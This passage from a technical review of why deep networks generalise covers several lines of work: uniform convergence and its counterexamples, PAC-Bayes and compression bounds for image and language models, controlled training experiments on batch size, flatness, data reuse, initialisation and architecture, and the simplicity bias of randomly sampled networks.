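Nagarajan and Kolter evaluated such bounds on a five-layer network of width 1,024. They trained it on MNIST samples of different sizes, updating the weights after every example, until it classified 99 per cent of the sample with a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while the bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times the data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and multiplied the bounds by nearly 5. The bounds rose because of their numerator, in which S grew in proportion to n and the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. The bounds depended on n more favourably when each update used a larger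 batch of examples, so the growth is not universal. But a theory of the learning curve must predict that error falls with more data in an ordinary training set-up, and these bounds rose in one.

A bound that is numerically useless could still rank networks correctly. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They trained over 10,000 convolutional networks, systematically varying common training settings, and examined how well more than 40 measures tracked generalisation. Some measures came from bounds and others from empirical observations. They reported surprising failures and some promising candidates. The blog essay *Do we know why deep learning generalizes yet?* interprets the study as showing that many measures taken from bounds correlate negatively with the generalisation gap, so networks with lower bounds tend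 to have larger gaps.

Averages over many networks can hide cases where a measure fails, so Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) looked for the worst cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*. They made 1,600,000 comparisons to test whether 24 measures of generalisation moved in the same direction as generalisation error when the experimental conditions changed. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set, but every measure always predicted the wrong direction in at least one set of conditions.

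The values can also vary widely when the network's behaviour hardly changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a standard image network, ResNet-50, on pictures of clothing and computed its path norm, one of the better-regarded measures of weight size. With one optimiser the path norm was around 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew, while with another at the same learning rate it was near 0.1 and fluctuated. Test error was almost the same with both. They also tested a more stable measure, from the PAC-Bayes family described below, and found nearly identical values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, though the error on these data sets differs greatly. That measure cannot answer the level question because it does not distinguish hard tasks from easy ones.

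### A counterexample to uniform convergence

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether uniform convergence could give a useful bound if the class of functions were chosen better. Their counterexample is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part equals 2yu, where y is the label, +1 or −1, and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with variance 32/D each, so their squares add up to about 32. The weights start at zero, and one pass of gradient descent adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label.

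On a new example, the signal weights contribute 2nu · 2yu = 4y, which has the right sign. The noise weights contribute a random amount of typical size 32√(n/D), because the noise in a new input is independent of the noise in the training inputs. If D is 1,000 times n, that typical size is about 1, so the classifier is almost never wrong.

On a training example, the noise weights include that example's own noise, which contributes about 32y and brings the total to 36y. If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and leave the signal and labels unchanged, the noise contributes about −32y, the total becomes −28y, and the same classifier gets every example wrong.

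Gaussian noise is symmetric, so a data set with its noise reversed is exactly as likely a draw as the original. Uniform convergence lets us discard a fraction δ of unlucky data sets, but we must discard the same ones for all classifiers. If δ is small, whichever ones we discard, some data set and its reverse both remain. The classifier trained on the first has test error near 0 but an error of 1 on the second. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that, for large enough D, even the tightest possible two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε, although it covers only the classifiers the algorithm returns, all of which have test error below ε.

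They found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. Test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). When they moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all of them, for training sets of up to about 60,000 points. They conjecture that deep networks learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has microscopic wrinkles around the training points. The wrinkles rarely affect a new example, but they make any bound that has to cover every data set useless.

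The result does not apply to training with explicit regularisation, such as weight decay, or to purely one-sided bounds, which existing techniques do not readily provide.

### Repairing the method

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proposes applying uniform convergence to a surrogate, a stand-in for the trained classifier. If the trained classifier has zero training error, its test error equals the surrogate's training error, plus the surrogate's generalisation gap, plus the difference between the two classifiers' test errors. A good surrogate has somewhat higher training error than the trained classifier and a much smaller gap.

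In one of their examples, inputs are strings of bits, and the classifier is right on every string except those made by flipping every bit of a training input. With 40-bit inputs and 1,000 examples, its test error is at most about one in a billion. But it misclassifies every string in the flipped training set, so uniform convergence fails. Their surrogate replaces the first k bits of each training input with random bits, so it doesn't depend on the original ones. Uniform convergence holds for the surrogate, and with k = 20 their formula limits the original classifier's expected gap to about 0.7 per cent.

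Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, made a smaller change by requiring training and test error to be close only for predictors of limited norm that fit the sample exactly. The reversed data set is then no longer a counterexample, because the classifier that fails on it does not fit it. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, proved a general theorem of this type for linear regression with Gaussian data and used it to recover the benign overfitting result of Bartlett and colleagues. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) proves bounds for a linear classifier and a two-layer network in settings where ordinary uniform convergence fails.

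So the method still works, but it needs stronger assumptions about the data. For linear regression, Negrea and colleagues use as their surrogate the fit to the noiseless labels, which an engineer never sees. Koehler and colleagues assume Gaussian inputs. Some such assumption seems unavoidable. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (2020) shows that any bound of a common type must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm solution. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues reach a broader conclusion in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023). According to Zhang and Louis's summary, it shows that uniformly tight bounds are unattainable for overparameterised models.

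A no-free-lunch argument suggests that a bound computed only from a network's weights and training set cannot be tight for every data distribution. Suppose we know only the weights and training set of a network large enough to fit any labels. The labels of unseen inputs might follow the network's predictions, or they might be random. The bound is the same in both cases, so it cannot be close to the true error in both. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, proposes that future bounds should include assumptions about the distribution, for example through unlabelled data.

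### Counting bits

Compression bounds avoid part of the difficulty by treating classifiers unequally. Suppose we fix a code before seeing any data, in which every classifier is a string of bits and no string is the beginning of another. For any such code, the values of 2^(−K), where K is the length of a classifier's string, add up to at most 1. We can therefore allow each classifier its own chance of failure, δ × 2^(−K), and the total is still at most δ. Putting this chance into Hoeffding's inequality gives

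test error ≤ training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

For n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.01, a classifier with a 10,000-bit code has an added term of about 0.26. At 1,000,000 bits the term is 2.6, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

If the training error is exactly zero, a better calculation is available. A classifier with test error ε gets n examples right with probability (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The same sharing-out of δ then gives

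test error ≤ (K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n,

or about 0.14 for the 10,000-bit classifier. That is close to the actual error of Inception, the better convolutional network in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues. But Inception's 1.65 million parameters take up about 53 million bits at ordinary precision, so the code would have to be more than 5,000 times shorter and still reproduce every training label.

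Unlike the VC bound, this bound distinguishes real labels from random ones. Recording 50,000 random choices among ten classes takes about 166,000 bits. A network that fits these labels contains the same information, so its code can almost never be shorter, and the bound is then at least 2.3.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single classifier to a probability distribution Q over classifiers. They replace K ln 2 with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between Q and a prior distribution chosen before seeing the data. This divergence is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a typical member of Q, minus the bits saved because any member will do. A network therefore takes fewer bits to describe if its weights can vary a good deal without harm. The prior need not be anyone's real belief, since the theorem holds for any prior, but the bound is vacuous if the prior gives little weight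 to the networks that training finds.

### Certified errors for image classifiers

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the best-known bounds of this type in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022). They write the network's weights as θ₀ + Aw, where θ₀ is a random starting point, A is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of numbers much shorter than the list of weights. Training adjusts only w, and a random seed reproduces θ₀ and A, so only w needs to be encoded. They round its entries to a few values and give the more common values shorter codes. Their best MNIST network takes up 0.38 kilobytes, or about 3,000 bits, compared with 60,000 training labels.

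The table gives upper bounds on test error, in per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. In the last column, the prior can depend on part of the training data.

| Data set | Guessing | Earlier best | Lotfi and colleagues | With a trained prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90 | 21.7 | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| FashionMNIST | 90 | 46.5 | 32.8 | 10.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90 | 89.9 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 100 | 94.6 | 44.4 |
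| ImageNet | 99.9 | 96.5 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The bounds in the last column are the smallest, but they explain the least about why test error is low. To get them, one trains a network on some of the data, uses the result as the prior, and then bounds only what the network learns from the rest. Lotfi and colleagues find that the best bounds leave almost nothing to learn in this second stage. Such a bound is in effect a held-out test, because nearly all the learning it was supposed to explain happened while the prior was being trained.

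The 58.2 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 is an achievement, since it covers the whole of training and is far below the error of random guessing. But it is about four times Inception's measured error, and it applies to a compressed network. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), which began this line of work on large image collections, described its own bounds as "far from tight", and that is still true of bounds for ImageNet.

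Zhang and Louis raise the further objection that these bounds mostly measure the quality of the compression scheme. When they examined the terms of the bounds separately, the compressed network's training error was large, and it rose with n until it tracked the test error. The divergence from the prior stayed almost flat as n grew, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is probably partly because the length of w largely fixes the length of the code. The term added to the training error still shrinks, since a fixed number of bits is spread over more examples. But where the training error makes up most of the bound, the theorem explains little, because it takes that error as given.

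### Certified losses for language models

Language models predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their error is usually measured as the average negative log probability, in bits, that they give the true token. This loss has no upper limit, because a model can give the true token a probability close to zero. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) limited the loss by mixing a small share of uniform guessing into the model's predictions. They also treated whole documents as the training examples, since neighbouring tokens are not independent.

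"Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models" certifies that a compressed version of GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, has a loss of at most 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for guessing. A loss of 12.12 bits is equivalent to choosing among about 4,500 equally likely tokens. The certified upper limit on the model's error in naming the next token is 96.41 per cent. The compressed model's measured loss was 10.53 bits, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary GPT-2, trained without compression, had a loss of only 4.35 bits, equivalent to about 20 tokens, but the same method gives a bound of 70.76 bits for that model, which is vacuous because guessing has a lower loss.

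Across five models with 124 to 849 million parameters, the certified loss stayed between 11.95 and 12.12 bits. Lotfi and colleagues interpret this as an improvement with size. The differences are small, but a sevenfold increase in parameters did not loosen the bound, since the code has to describe only the compressed list of adjustments.

Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead of documents. Because there are far more tokens, much milder compression is enough, and the bounds became non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. The guarantee is narrower, however, because it covers only how well the model would predict if the next token were redrawn for each context in the training data.

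Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, sharpened this approach for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best use of a fixed computing budget. Let C be the number of bits per parameter times ln 2, divided by 20. With a vocabulary of V tokens, the bound is

training loss + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + rounding loss,

where Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The largest term grows with C and not, as in earlier work, with √C. They give an illustration with 3 bits per parameter and 50,000 tokens, measuring loss in nats (one nat is 1.44 bits). The four added terms come to about 1.2, 0.03, 0.47 and 0.1, or 1.8 nats in all. The training loss is around 2 nats, so the certified loss is about 3.8, compared with 11 for guessing. They evaluated the bound on the Pythia family of open models and found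 that it improved with scale, as the measured loss did.

Much of the bound's strength comes from training on 20 tokens per parameter. If each token counts as an example, these models have fewer parameters than examples, so the puzzle of overparameterisation does not arise. The true gap is also much smaller than 1.8 nats, as Finzi and colleagues note.

Bounds from 2026 are not clearly tighter. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts active features inside the model instead of parameters. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.84 bits, looser than the 12.12 above, though for a model with lower training loss. For Gemma-2B its bound is 13.60 bits, compared with 17.97 for guessing. Other papers, such as *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), extend the method to new settings.

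### Where the short code comes from

A compression bound is conditional. If a network fits the training labels and has a short code, its test error is low. The theorem is true for every source of data, and it escapes the no-free-lunch theorem because the condition almost never holds. There are 10^50,000 ways to label the CIFAR-10 training images. Codes of up to 10,000 bits can reproduce fewer than 2^10,001 of them, which is less than one in 10^46,000. For real photographs, networks with short codes come reasonably close to the true labels, and nothing in the theorem says why. (Whether a short code deserves the name of simplicity, and whether that matters, is a separate philosophical dispute.)

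Finzi and colleagues estimate a model's complexity, the amount of information it has absorbed, by comparing its loss on each token when it first trained on that token with its loss on the same token at the end of training. They add up the decreases over all training tokens. For the Pythia models, this total grows only as about the square root of the number of parameters, so the information per token falls with scale. But the calculation takes the training curve as an input, and a different curve would have given a different total. They acknowledge that their argument does not explain why the complexity is low.

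Lotfi and colleagues compressed a convolutional and a fully connected network, each with 500,000 parameters. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the convolutional network had the shorter code and the better bound. When they shuffled the pixels, it lost this advantage and its bound became worse than that of the fully connected network, which was unaffected. With shuffled labels, both bounds were 100 per cent. The length of the code therefore depends on how well the architecture suits the images. The bound reflects this match, which was found by experiment rather than derived.

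## Training experiments that isolate what lowers test error

In many experiments, including the pixel-shuffling test of Lotfi and colleagues, researchers change one ingredient, hold the rest fixed, and measure the result again. They have done this with the optimiser, the supply of data, the starting weights and the architecture. Most of these comparisons keep the number of parameters the same, so they bear mainly on the level question. They measure how many points of accuracy an ingredient adds.

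### Small batches

Networks usually train with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, often a hundred or so, and updates the weights after each batch. One pass through the data is an epoch. The estimates are noisy, and many researchers have thought that this noise helps training find solutions with low test error. In 2016 Keskar and co-workers reported that large batches led to higher test error and to sharper minima, meaning solutions where a small change in the weights raises the training loss a lot.

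If the noise were essential, training without it should fail. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) tested this by training ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images in every batch.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
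| Full batch, same settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, ten times the epochs, gentler schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same with a cap on the gradient's size | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The full-batch network in the second row took only 300 steps, compared with 117,000 for SGD, and did not fit its training data well. With longer training and the cap, full-batch training reached about the same training loss as SGD and recovered 18 of the 20 missing points. Most of the apparent benefit of small batches therefore came from fitting the training data better.

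The last two points came from the gradient penalty. Because its steps have a finite size τ, SGD doesn't quite minimise the training loss L. Earlier calculations, which Geiping and colleagues build on, show that it approximately minimises

L(θ) + (τ/4) × (average over batches of ‖∇L_B(θ)‖²),

where θ stands for the weights and ∇L_B is the slope of the loss on one batch. This favours solutions at which the loss is nearly level for every batch separately. Geiping and colleagues added the extra term to full-batch training by hand, using fixed blocks of 32 images. Adding it to SGD changed little, as one would expect if SGD already has the bias. Adding simple random noise to the full-batch gradient was no substitute, and gave 61 or 79 per cent depending on the kind of noise.

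ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, over 200 per training image, and it did not overfit when trained without batch noise. This rules out batch noise as the reason large networks don't overfit. The small-batch bias did lower test error in this experiment, by about two percentage points.

Extra data improved accuracy more. Without random flips and crops, the modified full-batch method reached 89.17 per cent accuracy and carefully tuned SGD reached 90.07 per cent. Geiping and colleagues then made ten altered copies of every image in advance and trained on that fixed collection, with no randomness after the start. The full-batch method's accuracy rose to 95.11 per cent, so the six-point gain came from the additional images rather than the randomness of augmentation.

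### Flat minima

Gradient descent does limit curvature. In a one-dimensional bowl with curvature λ, a step of size τ multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − τλ. If λ is above 2/τ, each step overshoots by more than the last, so larger steps lower the maximum curvature at which gradient descent can settle. With steps of 0.1, that maximum is 20. In real networks, Cohen and co-workers found in 2020 that full-batch training raises the curvature to roughly this threshold, where it hovers while the loss continues to fall unevenly. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists this "edge of stability" among the simple empirical laws of the field.

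Lower curvature does not guarantee lower test error. The usual argument for a link, as with PAC-Bayes bounds, is that flat minima tolerate imprecise weights, so the weights can be encoded in fewer bits. But in a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten changes the curvature without changing the function. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) uses this kind of rescaling to show that solutions that fit the training data exactly but predict poorly can be as flat as the minima reached by training with large steps. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs simple convex problems in which flat solutions fail to generalise and sharp ones generalise perfectly.

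Studies of trained networks disagree on whether flatness predicts good generalisation. Geiping and colleagues note that flatness looked like the most promising predictor in the large study by Jiang and colleagues. According to *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability* (2025), Andriushchenko and colleagues found in 2023 that flatness had no notable correlation with good generalisation, and in various cases a negative one. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams found in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) that weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, sometimes with better test performance.

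An experiment in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) partly explains the disagreement. Most earlier studies varied the optimiser, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko varied the amount of training data. They trained one network on 60 MNIST digits and another on all 60,000, so both fitted the 60. They then moved each network's weights in 500 random directions and measured how far they could go before the loss on those 60 digits passed 0.1. The network trained on 60 digits was in a larger, flatter basin and classified 67.5 per cent of test digits correctly. The network trained on all 60,000 was in a sharper basin and classified 97.7 per cent correctly.

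Fan and colleagues found the same ordering at every training-set size they tried on MNIST and CIFAR-10, though not always on two small artificial tasks. When they kept the data fixed and used smaller batches, or an optimiser designed to find flat minima, flatter solutions predicted somewhat better. So flatness can help to rank the solutions that different optimisers find on the same data, but it gives the wrong order for solutions found with different amounts of data, which are the ones compared in a learning curve. Fan and colleagues' explanation is that good solutions exist in the small-data problem but occupy too little volume for training to find, and that adding examples shrinks the basins of poor solutions faster than those of good ones, until a good solution has the largest basin left.

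### Reused data and fresh data

Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, found a more useful way to divide up test error. First, train a network in the usual way, going over the same 50,000 images up to 100 times and stopping when training error reaches 1 per cent. Call its test error after t steps R(t). Next, train an identical network with the same settings for the same number of steps, but give it new images at every step. Call its test error E(t). Then

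R(t) = E(t) + [R(t) − E(t)].

The first term is the online-learning error, and the bracket is the extra error from reusing data. Suppose the ordinary network is wrong on 12 per cent of new images and its twin on 10 per cent. Training error is near zero, so the ordinary generalisation gap is about 12 points, but the bracket is only 2 points.

The equation is true by definition, so experiments were needed to show that the bracketed term is small. A fresh-data run needs 5 million images, far more than CIFAR-10 contains, so Nakkiran and colleagues used an image generator to make 6 million similar pictures and an accurate classifier to label them. They called the collection CIFAR-5m. They measured "soft error", which is one minus the probability the network assigns to the right label. For standard architectures at several learning rates, the two networks ended up with similar soft errors, although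 one had trained on 100 times as many distinct images. Among 500 randomly chosen convolutional designs, with 70,000 to 5.5 million parameters, the difference was often within 3 percentage points. Results were similar on real photographs of dogs and birds, where the ordinary networks trained on 10,000 images and the fresh-data networks trained on 155,000, as an approximation of an endless supply.

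A network that never sees an image twice cannot overfit, so any error in E(t) must have another cause. If the bracketed term is small, most of the ordinary network's test error has that same cause. Explaining the level of test error then means explaining how fast the network learns from fresh examples.

This also gives a reading of the learning curve. With more training examples, the ordinary network takes longer to reach 1 per cent training error, and in the meantime it follows its fresh-data twin further down. If T(P) is the number of steps it takes with P examples, then roughly

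ε(P) ≈ E(T(P)).

Nakkiran and colleagues found that a larger training set lowers test error more by lengthening training than by shrinking the gap in test error between training on reused examples and training on fresh ones. If E(t), the test error after t steps on fresh examples, falls as t^(−a), and T(P), the training time on P examples, grows as P^b, then the learning-curve exponent is ab. No theory predicts a or b for real images, so this doesn't explain why test error is as low as it is. But it restates the question usefully, because overfitting is no longer part of it.

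Nakkiran and colleagues leave open why the bracket is small, which is a version of the size question. It was larger with few examples and without data augmentation, and it was also large in a simple linear regression with 20 examples in 1,000 dimensions. Its size also depends on the measure used. The two networks had very different test losses even when their soft errors agreed, because repeated training makes a network overconfident. If real labels are noisy, a network that interpolates them will keep making extra errors that its twin avoids.

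Comparing reused with fresh data also changes how to interpret the small-batch results. Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, varied the batch size for image networks and for GPT-2 small on a large collection of web text. On reused data, small batches often led to lower final loss. On fresh data this advantage disappeared, and larger batches did better at any given number of steps. When Vyas and colleagues enlarged the batches partway through a fresh-data run, the loss dropped quickly and then matched that of a run that had used large batches throughout. The bias from batch noise therefore helps only when data is reused, so it cannot explain why language models trained in a single pass have low loss. Weight decay could still help on fresh data, which means that regularisers sometimes do something other than prevent overfitting.

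### Agreement between examples

In *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, Satrajit Chatterjee and Piotr Zielinski propose an explanation for why some data is quick to learn. Each training example has its own gradient, the change in weights that would most reduce the loss on that example. Gradient descent follows the average of these gradients, so changes shared by many examples add up, while changes that differ from example to example mostly don't. The shared changes barely depend on any single example, so they should also help on new examples.

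Their toy case is a linear model with six features and four training examples. Each example has one private feature, and all four share the sixth. The shared feature's component of the average gradient is four times as large as any private feature's. Training from zero therefore ends with a coefficient of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each private one, which fits every label exactly. For a new example with the shared feature, the model predicts 0.8, while the right answer is 1. If we delete the shared feature from the data, the model still fits all four labels, but it predicts 0 for the new example.

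To measure agreement, Chatterjee and Zielinski divide the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the separate gradients, then multiply by the number of examples, m:

m ‖mean of gᵢ‖² / mean of ‖gᵢ‖².

This can be read as the number of examples, including itself, that a typical example helps. It is 1 when the gradients are all at right angles to each other and m when they are identical. In the toy case it is 2.5. For ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, it peaked at about 40 and stayed near 20 while most of the learning took place. With random pixels in place of the photographs, it usually stayed below 5, although the network still fitted the training set.

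They also split each training batch into three groups and updated each weight with the median of the three average gradients, which removes changes that only one group's gradient would produce. When half the ImageNet pictures were replaced by noise, ordinary training memorised nearly everything, while the median method learned the real pictures without memorising the noise. The generalisation gap fell from 77 points to 26. On MNIST, discarding extreme gradients slowed memorisation of random labels more than it slowed learning from true labels.

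This is good evidence that weakly supported changes cause memorisation, but weaker evidence about the level of test error. On ImageNet with no added noise, the median method reduced the gap only from 47 points to 43. Chatterjee and Zielinski say they want to explain the gap, not the test loss, and they call their own bound extremely loose.

The measure also has problems. In AlexNet, an older convolutional network, the score for random pixels also reached 40, though the score for real photographs was more than twice as high. The expected contrast appeared only in a breakdown by layer, where the first layer's gradients were almost at right angles on random data. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) points out that a few difficult examples come to dominate the gradient once the network has learned the rest. It also quotes Chatterjee and Zielinski's earlier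 admission that the connection with generalisation "is complicated". *Coherent Gradients* (2020), which first stated the idea, left open whether it holds for language models, and the later measurements cover only images.

How much the examples agree also depends on both the network and the whole collection of examples. Chatterjee and Zielinski separated ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 learns early from those it learns late. A network trained on the late ones classified only 17 per cent of the early ones correctly, compared with 71 per cent for a network trained on other early ones. So the account connects fast learning with low test error, but we have to train the network to find out how much its examples agree.

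### How long the starting weights matter

Engineers choose the scale of the random weights from which training begins. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from 25 different scales, with ten random starts for each. With plain SGD, a low learning rate and batches of 128, every scale led to more than 99.5 per cent training accuracy. Test accuracy ranged from 85.0 per cent at the smallest scale to 58.6 per cent at the largest. The networks had the same architecture, parameter count and training data, and all of them fitted that data, so their size can't explain the difference in test accuracy.

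After 5,000 epochs of training instead of 300, the spread was still about 26 points. The spread was about 4 points with Adam or Muon, and 0.3 points with a higher SGD learning rate and strong weight decay. A standard well-tuned recipe removed the dependence entirely and gave the best accuracy in the study, 94.2 per cent.

A minimal example is a "network" that multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and has to learn that ab = 1. If gradient descent takes tiny steps, a² − b² never changes. Starting from a = b = 0.1, it ends at a = b = 1. Starting from a = 3 and b = 0, it ends near a = 3.02 and b = 0.33, and further training does not even them out. Weight decay shrinks a² − b² exponentially, and larger steps also change it.

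Das and colleagues measure training time by accumulated regularisation rather than epochs. For weight decay of strength λ, the measure is λ times the sum of all the step sizes. With a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128, the spread was 17.4 points when this measure was about 0.94, and less than one point when it was about 4.7. For plain SGD, the measure is the sum of squared step sizes divided by the batch size, and it reached only about 0.012 after 5,000 epochs at the low learning rate. They derive these measures for simple linear networks and use them as a guide for real ones.

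They conclude that the bias toward simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from initialisation. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it varied the scale of the initial weights within a few related architectures, all on CIFAR-10. Training can erase the effect of that scale without removing any bias that comes from the architecture.

### Architectures on the same data

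Nakkiran and colleagues compared a convolutional network with 6.6 million parameters to a fully connected counterpart, which they built by giving every connection its own weight. The counterpart has 1.17 billion parameters and can represent every function the convolutional network can. They trained both on 50,000 CIFAR-5m images with the same batch size and number of epochs. Both reached nearly zero training error, but the convolutional network had much lower test error.

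In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the fully connected network may have done worse than Inception because it was too narrow to express a good function. The fully connected network here was certainly wide enough. It did not lack computing power either, since its layer sizes imply roughly twenty times as much arithmetic per image as the convolutional network's. Overfitting cannot be the main reason for the difference between the two networks, because the difference was almost the same when both trained on fresh images. The convolutional network learned faster. The labels in CIFAR-5m came from a convolutional network and so might favour convolutional networks, but these also do better on the original CIFAR-10.

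The advantage of convolution grows with the amount of training data. Fan and colleagues report CIFAR-10 accuracies for a small convolutional network and a fully connected one. With 50 training images, they scored 23.0 and 19.7 per cent respectively. With 50,000, they scored 75.5 and 52.8 per cent. The gap grew from 3 points to 23, so convolution improves how much a network gains from additional examples.

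The evidence on transformers is weaker. Nakkiran and colleagues also trained a Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. As with the other architectures, its test error was about the same whether it trained on reused or fresh images. But they had not fully tuned it, so its test error is not a reliable basis for ranking it against the convolutional network. Pretraining on ImageNet helped both a transformer and a fully connected network learn CIFAR-5m faster from fresh images and reach lower test error when trained on reused ones. This suggests that useful assumptions about images can come from earlier data as well as from an engineer's design.

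The effect of a training technique can depend on the network. In the fresh-data runs, random cropping made little difference to ResNet but significantly hurt AlexNet and the fully connected network. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that ResNet was less affected because it averages its signals over the whole image, so shifting the image changes the average little.

Comparisons like these can establish that convolution lowers test error on CIFAR-10 by 23 points, and can rule out expressive power, computing power and overfitting as the reason. They can't explain why convolution helps on photographs, because the experimenter holds the photographs fixed. Shuffling the pixels shows that the benefit depends on their arrangement, but doesn't identify which regularity in the arrangement matters or predict how much convolution should help. That would require a mathematical description of the data, and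 Simon and colleagues concede that data distributions have so far "defied simple characterization".

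## Randomly sampled networks and the preference for simple functions

A network with convolution has lower test error than one without it, even when both have the same data, optimiser and training error, so part of a network's inductive bias must come from its architecture. Researchers can study that part alone by skipping training. They give a network random weights, record the function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. The functions that appear most often are the ones the architecture favours before training.

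### Seven yes-or-no inputs

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran this experiment on a case small enough to count. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network then computes. Many settings lead to the same function, and the probability P(f) of a function f is the share of random settings that lead to it.

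Valle Pérez and colleagues used the 128 possible strings of seven zeros and ones as inputs, so each function is a list of 128 yes-or-no answers, and there are 2^128 of them, about 3 × 10^38. The network had two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, with about 2,000 parameters in total, and could express almost all of these functions. If the functions were equally likely, ten billion random draws would almost certainly all be different, but some functions came up repeatedly. The r-th most common function had a probability close to 1/(89r), where 89 is the natural logarithm of 2^128 and not a fitted constant. By this formula, the most common function appears in about 1 per cent of draws. They estimate that the probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude, although a sample of ten billion can confirm only the top ten or so of those orders.

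The common functions were simple. Simplicity was measured by writing each function as a string of 128 answers and computing the string's Lempel–Ziv complexity, which roughly counts the new patterns that appear as one reads along it. A string of zeros scores low and a string of coin flips scores high. Every high-probability function scored low. Measuring complexity by the length of the shortest logical formula for a function gave similar results, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference.

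Consider a single unit with two binary inputs that outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise, where each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative. On the input (0, 0) it always outputs 0. If both weights are negative, which happens a quarter of the time, it also outputs 0 on the other three inputs. If both are positive, it outputs 1 on all three. If the signs differ, it outputs 1 on one or two inputs, depending on which weight has the larger absolute value. So the number of 1s is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with probability one quarter each. The function that always outputs 0 has probability one quarter, which is also the combined probability of the two functions with a single 1.

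*Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019) proves that the same holds for any number of inputs. With seven inputs, the function that always answers 0 has probability 1/128, and all the functions that answer 1 on exactly 64 of the 128 input combinations together have the same probability. Lopsided functions have short descriptions, so the result proves a bias towards simplicity, but only for a network with one unit.

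### The bound and what it leaves open

For deeper networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on a general bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

K(f), the Kolmogorov complexity of f, is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a = 1, adding ten bits to K(f) lowers the upper bound on the function's probability by a factor of about 1,000.

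This follows from a coding argument. Anyone who knows the network's design can work out every P(f) and give more probable functions shorter code words, with about log₂(1/P(f)) bits for each function. The design itself takes few bits to describe, so a function with a high probability always has a short description, and a complex function, which has no short description, can't have a high probability.

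The argument doesn't prove that any bias exists, because every function would satisfy the bound even if all 2^128 were equally likely. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence of bias in deep networks comes from sampling. K(f) is impossible to compute, so in practice they replace it with a compression measure such as Lempel–Ziv complexity. A partial proof covers infinitely wide ReLU networks. Mingard, Rees and colleagues review this work in the supplement to a later paper and report that the bias towards lopsided functions provably gets stronger with more layers.

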